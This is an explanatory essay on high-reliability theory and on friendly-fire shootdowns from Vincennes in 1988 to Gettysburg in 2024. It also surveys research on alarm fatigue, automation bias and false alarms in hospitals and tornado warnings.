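Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and a habit of learning from small errors. Authority to decide shifted to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could halt a landing. Such a low threshold for stopping makes sense because an aircraft waved off can usually go round again.

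Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose this as a hard case for Perrow's theory because the military had discipline, money and many layers of safeguards, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. If Perrow was right, the records should still contain serious failures that the safeguards had not prevented or had even caused.

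In one of the many cases Sagan found, the Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber flying near the Thule radar in Greenland to provide independent confirmation of an attack. If commanders lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed or only its communications had failed. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked to commanders like the start of a Soviet attack, which is the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

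Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow, and added that organisations learn poorly from near misses when their members have reasons to hide mistakes or blame someone junior. La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had described how certain organisations achieve good records, and had never claimed that these organisations could prevent every accident. A near miss is ambiguous evidence because it shows both that something failed and that something else stopped the failure from spreading.

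Even if the risk of accidental war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would have been about 64%, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Sagan's case therefore rests on how the safeguards failed, and it is persuasive on that point, especially about added safeguards that create new dangers. The decline in reactor trips is better evidence for the other side, because operators and engineers achieved it by learning from their errors over decades. But they had hundreds of trips a year to learn from, far more cases than meltdowns or accidental launches provide.

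## Ships and air-defence batteries that fired on misread tracks, from 1988

Unlike a reactor's operators, an air-defence crew has no safe state it can return to. Firing at the wrong aircraft kills the people in it, while holding fire may let an attacker kill the crew. The crew decides from a track, a computer's running record of one object's position, height and speed. In 1988 the computers of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly recorded a climbing airliner, but its crew reported a diving fighter. In Kuwait in 2003 the crew of an air-defence battery believed its software when it wrongly labelled a British jet as a missile.

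### Friend, foe or silence

A radar echo does not show whose aircraft it comes from, as Lieutenant Tyler's mistake at Pearl Harbor showed. Identification friend or foe (IFF) adds an exchange of radio signals. An interrogator on a ship or at a missile battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Among its modes, 1 and 2 are military, 3 is used by civil air traffic control, and 4 is military and encrypted, so an enemy cannot easily imitate it.

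A correct mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the system cannot identify a foe. An enemy will not reply, but neither will a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an airliner interrogated in a military mode. The interrogator may also lack the current codes. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and enemy missiles never answer, a missile is a hundred times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft. But if 500 friendly aircraft fly past for every missile, there will be five silent friendly aircraft for each missile, and a silent track will be friendly five times out of six.

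A mode 3 reply is also ambiguous, because both civilian and military aircraft can send one. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in every mode the ships could read and sometimes follow airline routes.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combined a powerful radar with computers that could follow hundreds of tracks. The Navy had sent the ship to the Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War, when American warships were escorting tankers. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. After that attack, under new rules, captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

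On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and his report compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony (in US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). The table gives times in UTC, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and distances in nautical miles.

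| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles, replying in mode 3 with code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The ship began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots; mode 3 only | The identification supervisor announced a mode 2 reply and a possible F-14 |
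| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire; some operators later recalled a descent from about this point |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | An operator began calling out updates at every pause on the voice circuit, and soon reported falling altitude |
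| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Two missiles left the ship; crew members later recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

The first missile hit at 13,500 feet, seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar had detected the aircraft. All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

### One stray reply

The F-14 label came from a single mode 2 reply, with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus could not have sent it, because its maker had never delivered an Airbus with mode 2. Fogarty traced the probable cause to a separate IFF display on the supervisor's console. When the supervisor selected an aircraft's track to query it, the equipment accepted replies from a small area around the aircraft, called the range gate. The gate did not move with the track, and the supervisor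 left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Layers of air near the sea were carrying signals unusually far that morning, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered.

Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while American ships had challenged only seven F-14s in about two weeks, so on an ordinary morning an aircraft from that airport was much more likely to be an airliner. The gunfight made a fighter more likely, since Iranian F-4s had taken off during a battle in April. The mode 2 reply was far stronger evidence of a fighter, provided it came from the aircraft on the screen, but nobody established that it did. The operator responsible for tactical information queried the track again and got only mode 3.

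The anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look for the flight in the airline schedule. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, the sailor missed it because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

The crew treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner was also likely to stay silent. By Cox's count, the ship sent seven of its warnings on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and three on the international one. The pilot was busy talking to air traffic control during the climb. Most warnings described an aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might not have realised it was meant for him. The clearest warning came from another American ship, the frigate Sides, about 40 seconds before the launch, and included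 the airliner's transponder code.

The Vincennes also pointed its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. According to the captain of the Sides, Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when they detected such a beam. An airliner has no receiver to detect one, so the aircraft's lack of reaction was some evidence that it was civilian.

### The descent that the tapes did not record

The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not display altitude. Someone had to select the track and read its altitude on a small console display. The tapes show that the airliner climbed throughout, but several operators testified that it had been descending.

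Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists for help and adopted the term "scenario fulfilment" for their explanation, which is that people who expect an event unconsciously read new evidence to fit it. In this account, the tactical information operator became certain that the track was an F-14 after the mode 2 report, then distorted what he saw in what Fogarty called "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The operator testified that he used every open moment on the circuit to update the commanders, and he was reportedly yelling near the end. The officer advising Rogers on air defence repeated the reports without checking the console in front of him. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two figures himself.

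Rogers rejected scenario fulfilment. In his memoir, quoted in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, he reports that the medical team found it "highly implausible" that five or more people would all misread their displays in the same way. But the people reading the displays shared voice circuits on which one man repeatedly announced a descent, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that their conclusions might not have been independent. This weakens his objection, because the announcements could have misled all of them, much as a shared cause can defeat redundant sensors in a reactor.

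Memory may also have played a part. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty found was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the plane was falling into the sea.

### A number used twice

The main rival explanation is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. The ships shared their tracks over a data link, and each new track received a four-digit number. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, while the Sides called it 4131. The computers matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131, freeing 4474. Another ship then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the A-6.

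Cox presents this explanation as established, but Roberts left the question open. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, had developed it in a 1992 thesis with help from Rogers. The tapes give it some support. At 06:52 an operator at a fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the system had it at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the supposed fighter flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385. Fogarty ruled out a different fault, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but he did not discuss the reuse of 4474 in his published report.

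The US Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* objects that Rogers had already announced that he intended to fire when the aircraft was still more than 20 miles away, and track number 4474 reappeared only at about the 20-mile point. The reused number therefore cannot explain his first intention. It could still have influenced his final decision, because he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark and fired only after hearing that it was descending.

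Nobody can settle the matter from the recordings, because the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. The two explanations could also both be true, since a reading from the A-6 could have started the reports of a descent, and a crew expecting an attack would have been unlikely to question them.

### The captain who kept quiet

The Sides, about 18 miles away, received much the same data as the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, accepted that the track might be an F-14 but judged it no threat. It was climbing and slow, it was sending out no radar signals, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. When he heard that Rogers intended to fire, he thought the better-equipped cruiser must know something that he did not, and said nothing. Carlson learned afterwards that his own specialists had recognised the airliner's transponder code. He later told the Naval Institute that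 he bore some responsibility for not pressing for a second look. (Cox writes that Carlson had identified an airliner, but Carlson's own account does not go that far.)

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, could have refused permission to fire, but he agreed and told the Vincennes crew to warn the aircraft first. His headquarters had no live data link, so he could not check the cruiser's reports.

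### Would the truth have changed the decision?

Crowe thought the mistakes had probably made no difference. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. But General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

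Crowe's argument implies a very low threshold for firing. If the transponder code, the climb and the position in an airline corridor were not enough to rule out a threat, almost any airliner on that route would have been at risk during a gunfight. Carlson's judgment is evidence against Crowe's argument, because Carlson had similar data and held his fire even while he thought the track was an F-14. But Carlson's ship was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

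Critics also blame Rogers for creating the time pressure. The Naval Institute notes that he had been heading towards the gunboats at top speed for half an hour and crossed into Iranian waters before he opened fire. A slower approach would have left more time to assess the air picture. Fogarty's public report concentrated on the last few minutes and omitted the crossing.

Early public statements repeated the crew's errors. Crowe first said the aircraft had been diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside the airline corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found no culpable conduct. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

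Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the range gate follow the selected track, and quoting an aircraft's transponder code in warnings. He also wanted crews to practise with drones that imitated airliners. The air-defence adviser had been handling radio reports about both battles, and Fogarty advised against giving him that job again.

### Patriot and the missile that was a Tornado

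The US Army's Patriot, a radar and missile battery, did more of the identification itself. It has automatic and semi-automatic modes. John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, described it in 2017 for CNAS, a Washington research institute, as one of the first American tactical weapons with "lethal autonomy".

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives this sequence:

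1. The pilot began to descend towards the base. A Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, was tracking the aircraft.
2. The software compared the track's flight profile with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Tornado matched, and a symbol on the screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF question and received no answer.
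4. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.
5. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board.

The symbol meant only that the track met certain criteria, not that it was probably a missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world. The inquiry thought that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria match more kinds of missile but also more aircraft, and coalition aircraft were constantly descending into Kuwaiti bases.

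The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This crew had practised recognising general types of threat but not false alarms. Training was partly responsible for the crew's automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's report over other evidence. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. This suggests the crew may have had a little more time than they thought, although the figure includes the missile's flight.

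The crew had little other evidence. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery had also not loaded the codes for mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, but also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, in which case the aircraft could not have answered in any mode.

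Ground staff had tested the IFF transponder before the flight, and the navigator had checked its switches at the proper times. Some power failures, however, set off no cockpit warning, and the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. Afterwards the head of Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controlling authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

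The American investigation emphasised the transponder more than the British one did. According to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and the crew followed its rules. According to both inquiries, a mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. The British inquiry is more useful for prevention, because some transponders will always fail and a battery needs another way to recognise the aircraft.

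### A known weakness

On 2 April 2003, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third case, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. On those figures, nine of the 11 objects they destroyed were real threats, a predictive value of 82%. That would be excellent for most alarms of a rare danger, but here the two false alarms each destroyed an aircraft.

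An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) attributed the problems to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three cases. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have a larger role in choosing targets. It also found that the identification systems had performed poorly and the Army could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

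### A radar that pointed the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences were expecting an American attack. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Shortly after 6 a.m., Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran, and an Iranian air-defence unit shot it down with two missiles fired about half a minute apart. All 176 people on board died.

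Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew of the mobile unit had failed to realign its radar with north after changing position, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the unit and flying north-west, but on the screen it appeared in the south-west, heading towards Tehran. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the permission the rules required. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, whose force operated the unit, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

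A misaligned radar rotates the whole picture but does not change a target's height, speed or distance. The operator's equipment could therefore still measure the target's climb to several thousand feet, whereas a cruise missile usually flies low. The alignment error explains why the airliner seemed to come from an unexpected direction, but does not fully explain why the operator took it for a missile. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence that Iran planned the shootdown. It blamed senior officials for keeping the airspace open to airliners while they expected an attack.

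### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired on two of the carrier's jets. The strike group had arrived only a week before. Hours before the shooting, it had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

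The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Gettysburg launched two missiles in the last minutes of 21 December, UTC, as the carrier's F/A-18s were returning from the attack. One missile shot down an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed a second jet, shaking it with turbulence, and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to Business Insider.

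The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that a target may be friendly, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's summary, published by SeaWaves, lists the causes as too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

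Base rates favoured friendly aircraft more clearly here than in the Vincennes case. A carrier that has just launched a wave of jets can expect nearly all of them back, and its escorts should know roughly when. But because of the Houthi missiles, an incoming track that night could also plausibly have been a missile.

### Who could have stopped it

| Case | Main source of error | Time available | Who could veto | What happened |
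|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | People misreported correct data | Under 4 minutes for the captain | The captain; the task force commander | The commander agreed without data of his own; the captain of the Sides kept his doubts to himself |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software criteria too broad; transponder silent | About 1 minute | The battery's crew | The crew trusted the classification |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Crew left the radar misaligned | About 10 seconds, according to the force's commander | The coordination centre | The operator's message failed, and he fired without permission |
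| Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew mistook returning jets for missiles | Minutes | The cruiser's officers; the strike group's commanders | The warning came too late for two jets; the crew did not fire on a third |

Nobody used a veto in time to prevent the first shot in any of these cases. A veto protects an aircraft only if the person who holds it has separate evidence and a reason to doubt the report. Less had the authority but no separate evidence, while Carlson had separate evidence but assumed the Vincennes had better evidence. The Patriot crew had authority and a little time, but its training discouraged doubt.

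The rules for a crew that lost contact with its superiors also differed. The Iranian unit was supposed to hold its fire, while the Patriot crew could still fire in self-defence. Holding fire protects airliners but leaves an isolated unit exposed, which gives its crew a strong motive to break the rule.

The Defense Science Board proposed a larger role for the operator, but this would have helped the Tornado only if the operator had also had better information. On the Vincennes, people were already responsible for identifying the aircraft, and they got it wrong. Fogarty considered visual identification the only sure way to tell an airliner from an attacker, since it does not depend on a transponder or on anyone's reading of a console. The United States did not have enough aircraft in the region to do this continuously.

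## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

Technicians on the DEW Line ignored a radar alarm that was usually wrong, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait believed a false warning and fired. Psychologists call the first reaction the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond more slowly to a real one or not at all. They call the second automation bias. The same person can react either way, depending largely on how often the device has been right and how easy it is to check.

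### Compliance and reliance

A silent alarm suggests that nothing is wrong, so Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is getting on with other work while it is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside when a monitor beeps is complying with it, and one who attends to another patient because it is quiet is relying on it.

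In principle, compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend on the alarm's predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true, and reliance (trusting silence) should depend on the share of silences during which there is no danger. These shares can differ greatly when the danger is rare. If real events occur once in a million checks, a detector that catches 99% of them may give 1,000 false alarms for every true one, yet it will miss an event only about once in 100 million checks, so its owner should doubt every alarm but trust its silence almost completely.

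Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm. The others had a voice alarm that was either perfect or wrong in 40% of trials, and the experimenters told them which error to expect. The last two columns of the table show how well the students did, with or without the alarm.

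| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' average response time | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm gave false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They still accepted 93% of its true alarms, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond to one, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted about a third of the false alarms.

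False alarms also reduced reliance, even though this alarm never missed a failure and the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Before any alarm in a trial, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The group whose alarm missed failures averaged 182, which was not reliably different from 243. That group had good reason to watch the gauge, but it still responded to alarms as quickly as the group with the perfect one, so misses, unlike false alarms, reduced only reliance.

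One possible reason people react more strongly to false alarms than to misses is that a false alarm is obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed. People who keep noticing errors may decide that the device is bad in general, whichever kind of error it makes. It is still unclear whether the difference comes from how noticeable the errors are or from people's trust in the system. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) set up a simulated drone task to investigate this in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*.

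Dixon's groups had only eight students each, and failures were far more common than in most real monitoring. An undetected failure could cost a student only part of a bonus. The experiment shows that false alarms harm the user's performance more than an equal number of misses. But a miss by a reactor alarm may be thousands of times as harmful as a false alarm, so the experiment does not show that the alarm's designer should accept more misses.

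### Answering some of the alarms

When people cannot easily tell true alarms from false ones, most respond to only some of the alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

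Psychologists call answering alarms about as often as they are true "probability matching", and it is usually a mistake. Suppose an alarm is true a quarter of the time and nothing distinguishes the true ones. To minimize expected harm, a person should answer every alarm if ignoring a real danger does more than three times as much harm as a needless response, and none if it does less. Someone who matches would answer only one alarm in four and ignore, on average, three-quarters of the real dangers.

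When people respond to alarms only as often as the alarms are right, they miss a larger share of real events as the danger gets rarer. If a detector gives a thousand false alarms for each true one, a person who responds this way would answer about one alarm in a thousand. The detector would still catch 99% of real events, but the person would respond to only about 0.1% of them.

Dixon's students did much better than they would have by matching their response rate to how often the alarm was true. Their alarm was true 56% of the time, but they accepted 93% of its true alarms because they had a gauge to check. People match when they can't check an alarm or don't have time to.

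### Accepting a wrong report

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the opposite error in the late 1990s. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how they put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the flight and prompted them to act. The instruments were always right, and the computer usually was too, but it gave no prompt for a few events and wrong directions for a few others.

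Students who had the computer responded to about 59% of the events it did not flag, while students without it responded to about 97% of the same events. Skitka's group called failures to respond to these events omission errors. When the computer gave a direction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, which is a commission error. In Meyer's terms, omission errors come from too much reliance and commission errors from too much compliance.

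Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make each kind of error. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can question a wrong direction but has no cue to check when the device is silent. The result for crews also fits what happened on the Vincennes, where several people shared the same voice reports.

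These results are compatible with the cry-wolf effect. Skitka's computer was right on most events, so following it was usually the correct choice, whereas Dixon's alarm was wrong almost half the times it sounded. A reliable device therefore has its own danger, because as its errors become rarer, people have less reason to look for them and less practice at finding them.

In a more recent study of who is most likely to rely too much on automated advice, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were inclined to accept it too readily, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants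 were members of the public who faced no real danger, so the results are better evidence of attitudes to AI than of how an air-defence crew would behave. They do suggest that a short introduction to a system may make its users more credulous.

*Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were shown tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked to accept or flag the figures that an AI had extracted from them. Some participants also had to correct each figure they flagged, and this extra work made them accept more errors. An employer who adds paperwork to each objection can therefore expect fewer objections. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

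### 187 alarms per bed per day

Hospital monitors produce many false alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

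Four nurses with research training reviewed 12,671 alarms of six types that warned of a dangerous heart rhythm, and judged 88.8% of them false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Two-thirds of the alarms for a stopped heart were false.

One patient, whose heart produced weak electrical signals in most of the sensor readings, set off 5,725 of the alarms, or 45% of those reviewed, so the overall figure depends heavily on one person. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, though, at least 79% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

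Many true alarms were also "nonactionable," the term hospital staff use for any alarm, true or false, that nobody needs to act on. The monitors correctly detected 502 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. An implanted device automatically ended 334 of these, all in one patient. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients.

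The alarms often had mundane causes. Brushing one's teeth can shake the electrodes enough to make the signal look like a fatal rhythm. On some of these occasions, one of the seven electrical readings still showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screen displayed only two of the others. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. One patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130, and nobody raised the limit.

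### Do nurses stop responding?

Hospitals call the cry-wolf effect alarm fatigue. A patient's death in 2010 made it widely known. Monitors had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's cardiac arrest, but none of the staff recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed nurses and found, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, that those who had recently had more alarms that required no action responded more slowly to the next one. A larger study by the same group covered 551 hours, 38 nurses and 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review, in *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, reports that only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms required action and that the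 median response time was 10.4 minutes.

The nurses were selective rather than neglectful. They responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Bonafide thought they were using rules of thumb to judge which alarms mattered. Only one alarm in 235 required action, so a nurse who ran to every one would have had little time for anything else. Fatigue still played a part, since responses slowed by 15% with each hour of the shift.

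Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, which analysed 396,011 alarms in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour, enough to roughly double the usual load at the two busier hospitals, lengthened the response to high-severity alarms by only one second. The same increase would add about 27 seconds for low-severity alarms. These times may not reflect how quickly staff checked on patients, since Drew and colleagues warn that staff may silence an alarm from the central desk without going to the bedside.

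These studies suggest that a heavy load of alarms mainly delays responses to the ones staff consider unimportant. That is sensible if the monitor's severity labels are right, but it leaves less protection for a patient whose decline begins with a "low-severity" alarm.

### Reducing the alarms

Hospitals can remove many alarms without new sensors. One American hospital adjusted its alarm limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% and cut alarms that required no action by 43%, according to the review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*.

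In *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) describe programming monitors at a children's hospital to wait before sounding, so that a brief abnormal reading could correct itself. They also set some alarms to sound only under additional conditions. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in the intensive care unit and 82% in the heart unit, and the reduction lasted at least two years. Emergency calls, urgent transfers and resuscitations did not increase. Nurses said they could respond better, but families did not report sleeping better.

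This is the best result among the recent studies, but the study compares one hospital before and after a change, with no control group. Resuscitations are also rare, so a small increase in harm could have gone unnoticed. As with a collision warning, delaying the alarm allows better evidence to accumulate but leaves less time to respond.

Better software can also help, though the evidence is weaker than the main figures suggest. *Reducing False Alarm Rates and Workload in ICUs* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter added to a Korean monitor to withhold alarms when the signal was noisy. The share of the monitor's alarms that were false fell from 72% in a first trial to 28% in a second. But the trials had only 17 and 11 patients, with different patients in each. A rival monitor used for comparison also improved, from 30% to 16%, which suggests that the second group was easier to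 monitor. The researchers recorded only events that set off an alarm, so they could not tell whether the filter had suppressed any real alarms.

Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications on quieter intensive care and found that benefits varied. They found limited evidence that the benefits last and limited evidence about patient safety.

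### Tornado warnings and air traffic alerts

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service tracks the share of its warnings that no tornado follows, which it calls the false-alarm ratio. This is one minus the predictive value, not the false-alarm rate of signal detection theory. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared this ratio with tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

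In 2011, tornadoes killed many people around Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false. James Spann, a local forecaster, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he had no doubt the false alarms had cost lives. Forecasters later became more cautious about issuing warnings. They gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave less notice of the others.

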